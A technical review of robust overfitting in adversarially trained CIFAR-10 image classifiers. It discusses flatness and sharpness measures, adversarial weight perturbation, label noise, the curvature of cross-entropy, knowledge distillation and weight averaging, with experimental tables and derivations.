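Their baseline is a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, with seven PGD steps per image. The learning rate starts at 0.05 and drops tenfold at epochs 60, 90 and 120. They estimated its robust loss on 1,000 images, using twenty-step PGD with ten random restarts. AutoAttack is unsuitable for this because it stops once it finds a misclassification instead of continuing to increase the cross-entropy.

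| | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Robust test error, PGD (%) | 52.3 | 61.0 |
| Robust test error, AutoAttack (%) | 54.6 | 62.8 |
| Robust test loss, PGD | 1.53 | 3.91 |

The final network's loss of 3.91 is much worse than the 2.30 of a uniform guess over ten classes, although the network still classifies 39% of the perturbed images correctly. The loss is the mean of $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability assigned to the true class, so it equals minus the logarithm of the geometric mean of $p_y$. That geometric mean is therefore $e^{-3.91}$, or 0.02, compared with 0.22 at the best checkpoint. A minority of images with very small $p_y$ can greatly reduce it.

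The loss can rise this much because it depends on confidence, while the error does not. If the attack already fools the network on an image and the true-class probability then drops from 0.2 to 0.01, the loss on that image rises by 3.0 but the error does not change. Under PGD, the error rose by 8.7 points between the two checkpoints. For those extra mistakes to account for the whole 2.38 rise in mean loss, the loss on each of those images would have to rise by about 27 on average. Most of the rise must therefore come from images that the network gets wrong at both checkpoints, but with more confidence at the later one. Rice and colleagues' loss curves did not show which images caused the rise.

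Stutz and colleagues also split the test images by whether the network classifies their clean versions correctly. The misclassified images, about a fifth of the test set, have an extremely high robust loss and account for most of the excess over 2.30. The network gets these images wrong without any perturbation, so the attack only makes it more certain of its mistake. But robust loss on the correctly classified images also rises late in training. Even if the misclassified fifth had a mean loss of 10, the others would still average about 2.4.

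### Measuring flatness

The argument for flat minima is that training loss and test loss have their minima at slightly different weights, and the same shift raises the test loss more when the curvature is higher. Suppose the training loss for a single weight w is $\frac{a}{2}w^2$, and the test loss is the same curve shifted by 0.1. Training ends at w = 0, where the test loss is $\frac{a}{2}(0.1)^2$. This is 0.05 when the curvature a is 10, and 5 when it is 1,000.

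To measure this in a real network, Stutz and colleagues change the weights w by a random amount ν, attack the images again, and record how much the robust loss rises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta;\, w+\nu)\Big] - \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta;\, w)$$

They average this over test images and ten random changes. The second term subtracts the network's original loss, so that a high loss alone does not make a network count as sharp. They call the result average-case flatness, but "average-case sharpness" is a clearer name because a larger value means a steeper rise. Worst-case sharpness replaces the average over ν with a maximum, which PGD approximates by adjusting the weights and the images together.

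The random changes come from a neighbourhood whose size depends on the weights in each layer l:

$$B_\xi(w) = \big\{\, w+\nu : \|\nu^{(l)}\|_2 \le \xi\,\|w^{(l)}\|_2 \ \text{for every layer } l \,\big\}$$

For average-case sharpness, ξ is 0.5, so a change to a layer's weights can be up to half as long as the layer's weight vector. For worst-case sharpness, ξ is 0.003 or less, because the loss rises very quickly in the worst directions.

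The neighbourhood has to be relative to the size of the weights because many different weights produce the same network. In a ResNet, a batch normalisation layer follows each convolutional layer and rescales its outputs to a standard size, so doubling the convolutional weights doesn't change the predictions. But a weight change of fixed length is then half as large relative to the weights, which makes the minimum look flatter. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) measures the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. It fell from 1,990 to 505 when Stutz and colleagues doubled these weights in their baseline, and rose to 7,936 when they halved them. Average-case sharpness stayed between 1.21 and 1.36 and worst-case sharpness between 6.48 and 6.50, and these small differences were due to random sampling.

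### Sharpness during training and across methods

In the baseline run, both kinds of sharpness increase as soon as robust test loss begins to rise, after epoch 60. The early-stopped network therefore lies in a flatter region than the final one. The same holds for every training method for which early stopping improved robustness.

Stutz and colleagues then compared the final networks from many methods. Entropy-SGD is an optimiser that favours wide valleys in the loss, and weight clipping keeps every weight between −0.005 and 0.005. AutoAugment applies a preset list of strong image transformations. GELU is a smooth activation function used in place of the usual one. The errors in the table were measured under AutoAttack and the losses under PGD.

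| Training | Robust error, test (%) | Robust error, training (%) | Robust test loss | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant learning rate | 62.9 | 37.8 | 1.92 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Plain | 62.8 | 10.7 | 3.91 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Label smoothing | 61.2 | 8.0 | 2.12 | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| GELU | 61.1 | 3.2 | 4.27 | 1.55 | 4.12 |
| Entropy-SGD | 58.6 | 46.1 | 1.59 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
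| Weight clipping | 56.5 | 39.0 | 1.48 | 0.41 | 4.57 |
| Label noise | 56.2 | 30.0 | 1.62 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 54.3 | 43.1 | 1.31 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| AutoAugment | 54.0 | 47.9 | 1.30 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9 | 43.2 | 1.18 | 0.32 | 1.20 |

Across all the networks, robust test loss had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case sharpness but only 0.54 with worst-case sharpness. Some of that difference may be noise, because retraining the baseline changed its worst-case sharpness from 6.5 to 5.1. Sharper networks also tended to have a larger late rise in loss and a larger gap between training and test loss. These results use the sharpness of the robust loss. The average-case sharpness of the clean loss had a correlation of just 0.27 with robust test loss.

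Flatness itself may help, or it may be a by-product of fitting the training adversaries less closely. In the training column, the networks with an average-case sharpness below 1 all misclassify at least 30% of their training adversaries, except with label smoothing, while the sharp ones misclassify about 10% or fewer. Stutz and colleagues note that the successful methods work by preventing the network from fitting its training adversaries fully.

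The relationship with robust error is also weaker than the correlation of 0.85 suggests. Entropy-SGD produced the flattest network in the table, but five others had robust error more than two points lower. Weight averaging, which its proponents also often justify by flatness, left average-case sharpness at 1.28. With only 1,000 test images, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so the small differences in the table mean little.

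### Adversarial weight perturbation

Correlations across methods cannot show that flatness causes robustness. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu, Xia and Wang proposed in 2020, is closer to an experiment because it is designed to flatten the minimum directly.

First, PGD perturbs the images against the current weights w, as in plain adversarial training. With these images x′ fixed, AWP then attacks the weights. It computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the weights and moves each layer a short distance uphill:

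$$\nu^{(l)} = \xi\,\|w^{(l)}\|_2\,\frac{g^{(l)}}{\|g^{(l)}\|_2}$$

Finally, it computes a new gradient at the shifted weights, but uses it to update the original ones:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla_w L(x';\, w+\nu)$$

In the one-weight example above, a shift of 0.1 from the bottom of the valley adds 5 to the loss if the curvature is 1,000, but only 0.05 if it is 10. Training on the shifted loss therefore favours the wide valley even when both valleys are equally deep. The shift ν is usually 1% of each layer's weight norm, and AWP finds it with one uphill step.

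Stutz and colleagues tried three sizes of shift.

| Shift ξ | Robust error, best (%) | Robust error, last (%) | Robust error on training images, last (%) | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 62.8 | 10.7 | 1.22 | 6.49 |
| 0.001 | 54.6 | 58.7 | 18.3 | 1.44 | 13.82 |
| 0.005 | 53.3 | 55.0 | 31.8 | 0.54 | 4.46 |
| 0.01 | 53.6 | 54.3 | 43.1 | 0.35 | 2.68 |

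At the largest shift, the rise in robust error shrinks from 8.2 points to 0.7, and the final robust loss is 1.31 instead of 3.91. The final network is about as robust as the early-stopped baseline. The best checkpoint improves by one point, which is within sampling error. In the MLCAT experiments on the full test set, though, weight perturbation raised peak robustness by about two points. Final clean error rises from 20.2% to 21.4%.

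The result for the smallest shift does not fit the flatness explanation well. AWP with this shift lowered the final robust error by four points but left the network sharper than the baseline on both measures, with more than twice the worst-case sharpness. The robust error on training images, by contrast, rises steadily with the size of the shift. AWP may work partly because the shifted weights make it hard for the network to fit its training adversaries closely. If so, its results do not isolate the effect of flatness.

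### Lower loss without lower error

Label smoothing and label noise give the network nearly the same average target. In these experiments, label smoothing with strength 0.3 sets the target for the correct class to 0.7 and divides the rest among the other nine classes. Label noise with strength 0.3 gives 30% of the images in each batch a label drawn at random from all ten classes. On average, a tenth of these labels are correct, so the average target for the correct class is 0.73. In both cases, the attack uses the true labels, and only the training step uses the altered ones.

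Smoothing cut the robust loss from 3.91 to 2.12, and noise cut it to 1.62. But smoothing lowered the robust error by only 1.6 points, while noise lowered it by 6.6. Smoothing also reduced average-case sharpness by almost half. A network can therefore become much flatter and have a much lower robust loss while the attack still fools it on nearly as many images.

Stutz and colleagues explain this by comparing the loss with that of a uniform guess, which is about 2.30 for ten classes. If an image's loss is above 2.30, its true class has a probability below 0.1, so some other class has a probability above 0.1 and the prediction is wrong. Lowering the loss on that image from 6 to 2.5 makes the network less confident in its mistake but cannot correct it. Across their networks, a lower mean loss had little effect on robust error when the mean was above about 2.3, and reduced it more clearly below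 that. The threshold is exact for a single image but only approximate for a mean. For example, the network with a constant learning rate has a mean loss of 1.92, yet its robust error is as high as the baseline's.

They suggest that label noise does better than label smoothing because of its additional randomness. The training errors are consistent with this. The network trained with label smoothing misclassifies only 8.0% of its adversarial training examples, fewer than the baseline, so softer targets did not stop it from fitting them. The network trained with label noise misclassifies 30.0%. As in NoiLIn, the random labels keep changing, so the network cannot fit them as closely.

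### The curvature of cross-entropy

Sharpness is hard to separate from confidence, because the curvature of the loss depends on the predicted probabilities. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is p − **y**. The label **y** is constant, so differentiating again means differentiating the softmax:

$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} p_k(1-p_k) & \text{if } j = k \\ -p_k\,p_j & \text{if } j \neq k \end{cases}$$

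In matrix form, the second derivative of the loss is

$$\nabla_z^2 L = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

The label has dropped out, so a confident mistake has the same curvature in the logits as an equally confident correct prediction. The matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and they sum to its trace:

$$\sum_k p_k(1-p_k) = 1 - \|p\|_2^2$$

The trace is 0.9 for a uniform prediction over ten classes, 0.62 when one class has a probability of 0.6 and the others share the rest equally, and 0.02 when one class has a probability of 0.99. As the prediction approaches certainty, the trace and every eigenvalue go to zero.

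The curvature with respect to the weights inherits this. The last layer multiplies a vector of features h by a weight matrix W to produce the logits. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, uses the fact that its Hessian is the matrix above combined with the products of the features, so that its trace is $\|h\|_2^2(1-\|p\|_2^2)$. For the weights of the whole network there is a second term:

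$$\nabla_w^2 L = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J + \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\nabla_w^2 z_k$$

where J contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. If a prediction is confident and correct, both terms are close to zero. If it is confident and wrong, the first term vanishes but the second does not, because p − **y** is then close to 1 for the predicted class and −1 for the true one.

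This seems to predict that networks get flatter as they grow more confident, yet Stutz and colleagues found the opposite. Much of the difference comes from the size of the weight changes. Curvature describes very small changes, whereas average-case sharpness uses changes up to half the size of the weights. Suppose a two-class network prefers the correct class by a logit margin of 0.2, and a random change in the weights moves this margin up or down by 0.4. If the last layer is multiplied by 10 or 100, the random changes to it grow by the same factor, because they are scaled to the size of the weights.

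| | Original | Last layer × 10 | Last layer × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| Confidence | 0.55 | 0.88 | almost 1 |
| Curvature in the logits (trace) | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.000000004 |
| Loss before the change | 0.60 | 0.13 | almost 0 |
| Loss if the margin rises | 0.44 | 0.002 | almost 0 |
| Loss if the margin falls | 0.80 | 2.13 | 20 |
| Average rise in loss | 0.02 | 0.94 | 10 |

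The three networks make the same predictions as each other, both before and after the change in weights. But as confidence grows, the curvature nearly disappears while the average rise in loss becomes 500 times larger. Growing confidence can therefore make a network look flatter or sharper, depending on the measure.

Some of the sharpness that appears after epoch 60 could come from larger logits, which also raise the robust test loss by increasing the loss on misclassified examples. That alone would produce a correlation between sharpness and robust test loss. The scaling test that Stutz and colleagues ran does not rule this out, because they rescaled only the convolutional layers, where batch normalisation cancels the change, and not the last layer, where nothing does. This could be checked by dividing each network's logits by its own constant, so that all the networks have the same mean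 confidence on adversarial test examples, and then measuring sharpness again. Any remaining relationship with robust error would be better evidence that flatness itself matters.

### Training images or test images

The argument about shifted valleys concerns the training loss, because training minimizes that loss, but Stutz and colleagues took most of their measurements on test images. The final weights are not at a minimum of the test loss, so the test loss may slope upwards in some directions. A small step of length r in the steepest direction raises it by about r times the length of the gradient, whatever the curvature. Worst-case sharpness on test images therefore reflects slope as well as curvature.

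Sharpness on test images is also not very useful for predicting test loss, since anyone who can measure it already has the test loss. When Stutz and colleagues measured average-case sharpness on 1,000 training images, it still correlated with robust test loss, but the points were more scattered. This weaker relationship is arguably more important, because sharpness on training images could actually be used to predict test loss. The objection about confidence still applies, however, because a network with large logits on its training adversaries will probably have large logits on test adversaries too.

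Opazo shows how slopes in the loss on individual examples can cause problems even at a perfect training minimum. Suppose there are three training examples, all with the single feature x = 1, two from class 1 and one from class 0. The average loss is lowest when the model gives class 1 a probability of 2/3. The gradients of the three losses with respect to the class 1 logit are then −1/3, −1/3 and 2/3, which average to zero even though the loss on each example still has a slope.

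A robustness certificate that Walter and colleagues published in 2026 leaves this slope out. It uses the curvature at the training minimum to bound how much the loss can rise when the input changes. In Opazo's example, moving x from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a class-1 example by 0.00232, more than 210 times the bound of 0.000011. Opazo also tested five trained CIFAR-10 ResNets by changing the last-layer features of 2,048 test images in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For changes of up to 0.3% of the features' length, the rise in loss exceeded the curvature estimate in every case. Although Opazo changed internal features rather than pixels, the results show that low curvature does not guarantee a stable loss.

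Opazo also objects that the curvature estimate behind the certificate is not invariant. Adding the same vector to every row of the last layer's weight matrix adds the same number to every logit, which leaves the softmax predictions unchanged. The curvature estimate, however, can grow without limit because it includes the size of the weights. The neighbourhood that Stutz and colleagues use would grow as well, so their measure also depends partly on how the network is parameterised. This probably had little effect on their results, because the entries of p − **y** sum to zero, so the cross-entropy gradient never shifts all the rows in a common direction, and weight decay shrinks any common component present at the start.

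### When sharper networks are better calibrated

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) found that sharper networks are often better calibrated in ordinary training. They trained ResNet-18 networks from ten random starting points with several kinds of regularisation, including sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which shifts the weights to raise the loss before each training step, much as AWP does. They measured relative flatness, which scales the curvature of the last layer by the size of its weights. As with the measures above, a larger value means a sharper minimum.

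| Dataset | Training | Test accuracy (%) | ECE, clean test images | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Baseline | 72.0 | 0.186 | 35 |
| CIFAR-10 | SAM | 79.4 | 0.108 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10 | Augmentation + SAM | 90.8 | 0.014 | 4,971 |
| CIFAR-100 | Baseline | 53.0 | 0.220 | 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | Weight decay | 52.1 | 0.099 | 137 |

On CIFAR-10, calibration is worst in the flattest network and best in the sharpest. These two networks also differ greatly in accuracy, so it is hard to say what improved the calibration. The CIFAR-100 comparison is cleaner because accuracy barely changed. Weight decay more than halved the ECE there, and the resulting network was four times as sharp.

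Mason-Williams and colleagues interpret sharpness as a sign that the network has learned a more complex function. In support, they trained small networks to separate two concentric circles of points. When the circles were closer together, the networks still classified every test point correctly but ended in sharper minima.

The image results may have a simpler explanation, which is that the curvature of cross-entropy vanishes as a network becomes certain of its predictions. The CIFAR-10 baseline fits its training set perfectly, but its accuracy is 28 points lower on the test set. If it is almost certain about every training image, the curvature there is close to zero and the network counts as very flat, and the same certainty makes it badly overconfident on test images. Data augmentation keeps it less certain, which improves calibration and leaves more curvature. On this account, flatness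 on training images is partly a symptom of overconfidence.

None of these networks was adversarially trained, and Mason-Williams and colleagues tested them on common corruptions such as noise and JPEG compression, not on attacks. Their results therefore do not contradict the correlation that Stutz and colleagues found, but they show that a flatter minimum does not guarantee better calibration.

Flatness can come with poor calibration in robust networks as well. Stutz and colleagues measured eight published robust models and report that these were both flatter and more robust than their own networks. Among the eight, however, sharper models tended to have lower robust error, with a rank correlation of about −0.6 between average-case sharpness and robust error. The most robust model, with an error of 40.8%, is also the sharpest, at 0.70. With only eight models, which differ in size and training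 data, this could easily be chance. The flattest model, at 0.08, classifies 85% of clean test images correctly, but it is severely underconfident, since its clean loss of 1.84 corresponds to a typical true-class probability of 0.16. Small logits would make it look flat, just as large logits made the network in the example look sharp.

### Step size and sharpness

Sharpness also depends on the learning rate. In a valley with curvature a, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηa. If a exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last and training cannot settle there. With η = 0.05 the limit is 40, and dropping η to 0.005 raises it to 400. In ordinary training with full-batch gradient descent, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian tends to rise to 2/η and stay near it, a pattern called the edge of stability.

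Adversarial training does not seem to follow this rule. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) found that with a constant step size, sharpness first rises and then oscillates downwards to well below 2/η. They saw this with different architectures, datasets and attacks, and a simplified min-max model they analysed also settles below the limit. This casts doubt on the explanation of robust overfitting that the rule suggests, in which lowering the learning rate at epoch 60 lets the network settle into a sharper valley that was previously unstable.

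Feng and Paudice's result need not conflict with the rise that Stutz and colleagues observed. Feng and Paudice used full-batch gradient descent, never lowered the learning rate, and held the adversaries fixed when computing the curvature. Stutz and colleagues used small batches, lowered the learning rate three times, and attacked the images again after every change in the weights. With cross-entropy loss, growing confidence could also reduce the largest eigenvalue while average-case sharpness rises.

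A high learning rate can keep a network flat without making it robust. When Stutz and colleagues held the learning rate at 0.05 for the whole run, average-case sharpness ended at 0.44, about a third of the baseline's, and worst-case sharpness at 0.90, compared with the baseline's 6.48. The final robust error was 62.9%, compared with 62.8% for the baseline. The run's best checkpoint had an error of 58.9%, 4.3 points worse than the baseline's best.

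## Distillation and weight averaging

Some remedies for robust overfitting act on the weights, such as adversarial weight perturbation, and others act on the labels, such as temporal ensembling and label noise. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined one of each kind. They changed the labels with knowledge distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to match the class probabilities of another (the teacher). They also used stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages the weights the network passes through late in training. The combination raised robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points and clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points across five datasets. Later experiments showed that averaged weights can still overfit, and that some of the most robust teachers produce students that are less robust than networks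 trained without a teacher.

### Learning from two teachers

The training loss is a weighted sum of three terms, as AI-SCHOLAR's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression* describes it:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\mathrm{rob}} + \lambda_2 D_{\mathrm{robust}} + \lambda_3 D_{\mathrm{ordinary}}$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on training adversaries with one-hot labels. The second is a distillation loss with an adversarially trained teacher, and the third is a distillation loss with an ordinarily trained one. A common form of distillation loss is cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities q in place of the label:

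$$D = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k, \qquad q_k = \frac{e^{u_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

Here p is the student's prediction, u contains the teacher's logits, and T is the temperature. A temperature above 1 brings the teacher's probabilities closer together. For logits of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at a temperature of 1, but 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 2.

The gradient of this loss with respect to the student's logits is p − q. It reaches zero at finite logits when the student matches the teacher, whereas the gradient for a one-hot label stays nonzero at any finite logits.

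In VITA-Group's code for the method (2021), the two teachers are the ordinarily trained network with the highest clean accuracy and the adversarially trained network with the highest robust accuracy. The robust teacher is therefore an early-stopped network, and the student can learn from its uncertainty about perturbed images. The ordinary teacher isn't robust, so it is presumably included to improve clean accuracy. Both teachers must be trained first, so distillation takes much more computation than early stopping.

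According to AI-SCHOLAR, Chen and colleagues suspected that networks overfit to the adversarial examples generated early in training. This is a little odd, because the attack makes new examples every epoch and doesn't reuse the early ones. But even if this suspicion is wrong, softer targets could help for the reasons Dong, Xu and colleagues gave.

### How soft the target should be

Dong, Liu and Shang followed their work on low-quality images with *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021), which tests distillation from the robust teacher alone. Like Dong, Xu and colleagues, they argue that one-hot labels are too confident for perturbed images, and they treat this mismatch as label noise. Their training target mixes the teacher's softened probabilities with the one-hot label:

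$$\lambda\, q(T) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{y}$$

In one version, they used T = 2 and λ = 0.5, values they credit to Chen and colleagues. In the other, they chose T and λ by minimising cross-entropy on perturbed validation images, much as Guo and colleagues fit a temperature to calibrate a network. The table gives accuracy in percent for a PreActResNet-18, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

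| Dataset | Training | T | λ | Robust, best | Robust, last | Fall | Clean, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | – | – | 47.35 | 41.42 | 5.93 | 84.91 |
| | Distillation, fixed settings | 2 | 0.5 | 48.76 | 46.33 | 2.43 | 85.49 |
| | Distillation, fitted settings | 1.47 | 0.80 | 49.05 | 48.80 | 0.25 | 84.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | – | – | 24.79 | 19.75 | 5.04 | 57.42 |
| | Distillation, fixed settings | 2 | 0.5 | 25.77 | 23.58 | 2.19 | 60.04 |
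| | Distillation, fitted settings | 1.53 | 0.83 | 26.36 | 26.24 | 0.12 | 59.05 |

With the fixed settings, distillation removes more than half of the late drop in robustness, but its last checkpoint is still less robust than the best checkpoint of plain training. With the fitted settings, the drop nearly disappears, and the last checkpoint beats plain training's best by 1.45 points on both datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has two hundred classes, the drop shrinks from 1.80 points to 0.68 with the fixed settings and disappears with the fitted ones.

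The two pairs of settings differ mostly on images that the teacher gets wrong. In the earlier example, the teacher has logits of 4, 2 and 0. If the first class is correct, its target is 0.83 with the fixed CIFAR-10 settings and about 0.80 with the fitted ones. If the second class is correct, its target is 0.62 with the fixed settings but only 0.36 with the fitted ones, which is less than the target for the teacher's mistaken choice. The fitted settings thus put much less pressure on the student to memorise the labels of difficult images, which fits the idea that those labels cause much of the damage.

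Dong, Liu and Shang also prove that some temperature, and then some value of λ, brings the target at least as close to the true class probabilities as the teacher's prediction. These guarantees are weak, because setting both the temperature and λ to 1 leaves the teacher's prediction unchanged and already satisfies both theorems. The accuracies in the table are better evidence.

### How weight averaging works

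Izmailov and colleagues introduced SWA for ordinary training in 2018. It keeps a second copy of the weights, which does not take part in training. At regular intervals, usually once per epoch, SWA adds the current weights θ to a running average of the n checkpoints it has already collected:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}} \leftarrow \frac{n\,\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}} + \theta}{n+1}$$

Weight averaging usually starts late, because early weights come from a network that still classifies badly. In adversarial training, a natural starting point is the first drop in the learning rate, which comes at epoch 100 in Rice and colleagues' schedule.

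SWA grew out of fast geometric ensembling. According to AI-SCHOLAR, that method repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate during the last fifth of training, saves the weights at each low point, and combines the saved networks' predictions. SWA approximates this with a single network, so a prediction takes no longer than usual.

The effect on confidence is easiest to see in predictions. Suppose two checkpoints give different predictions for an image whose correct class is the first of three.

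| | Logits | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 5, 1, 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Checkpoint B | 1, 3, 0 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 2.17 |
| Average of the logits | 3, 2, 0 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Average of the probabilities | – | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.61 |

Both checkpoints have a confidence above 0.80, but their averaged logits give a confidence of only 0.71. If both had produced the logits 5, 1 and 0, the average would have kept the confidence of 0.98. Averaging therefore makes a prediction less confident only where the checkpoints disagree, while raising the temperature of a finished network makes all its predictions less confident. Averaging also lowers the loss, from a mean of 1.10 for the two checkpoints to 0.35 for their averaged logits.

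Averaging weights is the same as averaging logits only if the logits depend linearly on the weights. They do in the last layer when its inputs stay fixed, but not in a whole network. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. The weights 2.1 and 1.9 multiply the input by 3.99, and so do 1.9 and 2.1. Averaging them gives 2 and 2, which multiply it by 4, nearly the same. But the weights −2 and −2 also multiply the input by 4, and averaging them with 2 and 2 gives a network that always outputs zero. Weight averaging works for checkpoints from late in one training run because they are usually close together. It can fail completely for two networks trained separately, even if they make identical predictions.

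Batch normalisation needs an extra step after weight averaging. Its layers store the mean and variance of their inputs and use them to rescale new inputs, but the stored values do not fit the averaged weights. Suppose a layer's input is a weighted sum of two independent signals, each with variance 1. One checkpoint uses only the first signal and the other only the second, so both store a variance of 1. Averaging the weights gives each signal a weight of 0.5, which reduces the input's variance to 0.5. If the layer kept the stored variance of 1, its outputs would be about 30% too small.

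After the weights are averaged, one more pass of training images through the network records new means and variances for its batch normalization layers. Without this step, the network could become less accurate, or less confident for reasons unrelated to disagreement between checkpoints.

### What the combination achieved

Chen and colleagues report gains for PGD, TRADES and FGSM training, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbation budgets. According to AI-SCHOLAR, the gains also held for three other architectures, including a WideResNet-34. Clean accuracy improves much more than robust accuracy. In Dong, Liu and Shang's experiment, the robust teacher alone raised clean accuracy at the best checkpoint by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, so most of the clean-accuracy gain in Chen and colleagues' results probably comes from the ordinary teacher, weight averaging or longer training. Chen and colleagues present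 their method as a better compromise between clean and robust accuracy than early stopping.

Distillation has a history of appearing to improve robustness when it does not. *LTD* (2021), a paper on low-temperature distillation, reports that several groups found an early method, defensive distillation, to be unreliable. This method trains the student with a high softmax temperature, then resets it to 1 for testing. Suppose training at a temperature of 20 produces logits of 40, 20 and 0. During training, the softmax input is 2, 1 and 0, which gives a confidence of 0.67. During testing, the input is the full logits, and the confidence is so close to 1 that the gradient PGD follows almost vanishes.

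Chen and colleagues used transfer attacks to check for this kind of gradient masking and concluded that it did not explain their results. These attacks create adversarial examples against one network and test them on another. If a network seems robust only because its gradients are a poor guide for PGD, adversarial examples from a network with useful gradients may still fool it. Transfer attacks are usually weaker than attacks on the network itself, though, so withstanding them does not establish robustness. For distillation, Dong, Liu and Shang's AutoAttack results are stronger evidence, because AutoAttack includes a search that does not use gradients.

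The evidence on smoothness is mostly visual. AI-SCHOLAR describes plots in which the combined method has a flatter loss surface than plain training. Plots made with t-SNE, which arranges a network's features in two dimensions, also show the classes more clearly separated than with label smoothing, even for perturbed images. But t-SNE can distort the distances between groups, and a plot of the loss covers only a few directions. Stutz and colleagues found that weight averaging did not reduce average-case sharpness. The code's documentation says the method flattens the "input space", meaning that the loss changes little when the pixels change. This is close to restating that the network is robust, and does not show that its weights lie in a flat minimum.

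Chen and colleagues judged their remedies by accuracy, not calibration. Distillation pushes the student toward lower confidence, and weight averaging lowers confidence wherever checkpoints disagree, so both could plausibly reduce overconfidence on adversarial test examples. On clean images, where adversarially trained networks are often already underconfident, lower confidence could make calibration worse.

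### Averaging after overfitting has begun

Many later methods use an exponential moving average (EMA) instead of SWA's equal weighting. Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, update it at every training step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

The decay rate τ determines how quickly old weights lose influence on the average. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022) gives 0.995 as a common value. With batches of 128 images, an epoch on CIFAR-10 has 391 steps, so at this decay rate weights from more than one epoch ago make up only 14% of the average. This EMA smooths out fluctuations between batches, but the best checkpoint soon contributes little to it.

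Gowal and colleagues found in 2020 that weight averaging improves robustness for a wide range of networks and datasets. Rebuffi and colleagues confirmed the benefit but showed that averaging does not prevent robust overfitting. In their experiments, the averaged network's robust accuracy under forty-step PGD also declines after the learning rate drops two thirds of the way through training, because the average contains more and more overfitted weights. They accept the argument that averaging flattens the loss surface and narrows the gap between training and test robustness, but this flattening is evidently not enough to prevent robust overfitting.

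A simple model shows why. Write the weights at checkpoint i as

$$\theta_i = \theta^* + b + n_i$$

where θ* is a good solution, b is a shift that comes from memorising the training set, and $n_i$ is the random fluctuation at that checkpoint. Averaging many checkpoints makes the fluctuations cancel, but it leaves b in place because all the checkpoints share it. In the same way, averaging predictions reduces confidence only where checkpoints disagree. If they have all memorised the same label, the average is just as confident as they are.

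SWA can also have this problem, even though every checkpoint it collects stays in the average. If it collects one checkpoint per epoch from epoch 101 to epoch 200, and robust accuracy peaks just after epoch 100, about nine tenths of the average comes from checkpoints more than ten epochs past the peak. Stopping the average early would avoid this, but averaging would then supplement early stopping, not replace it. The late fall that Wang and colleagues saw without generated images supports this view, since it happened despite weight averaging.

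Weight averaging also helps when there is no robust overfitting to prevent. When Rebuffi and colleagues added images from a large external collection, robust accuracy no longer fell late in training, but weight averaging still improved it. The benefit in this case probably comes from removing fluctuations between epochs, which were large in Rice and colleagues' run with extra unlabelled images.

Other methods feed the average back into training. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (2020) frequently replaces the network being trained with the averaged one, so later attacks and updates start from the average. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) interpolates between sets of weights to counter both overfitting and oscillations in robustness. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial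 Training* (2023) uses the network's own weight average as its distillation teacher. Unlike SWA, these methods can change which weights the network reaches, so they might reduce b itself.

### Robust teachers that produce weak students

Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, found that a more robust teacher often does not produce a more robust student. They used public robust networks as teachers for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and distilled with RSLAD, which uses the teacher's outputs both to train the student and to generate adversarial examples.

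The table compares four of the teachers, all Wide ResNets. One is from *LTD*, whose first author is a different Chen, and the others are from Rebuffi et al., Bartoldson et al., and Gowal et al. In each architecture name, the first number is the depth and the second is the width factor. The late fall is measured on the student under twenty-step PGD.

| Teacher | Architecture | Teacher, AutoAttack (%) | Student, AutoAttack (%) | Student, late fall | Adversarial variance |
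|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTD | 34-10 | 56.94 | 52.21 | 0.15 | 0.006 |
| Rebuffi | 70-16 | 64.20 | 50.94 | 0.20 | 0.027 |
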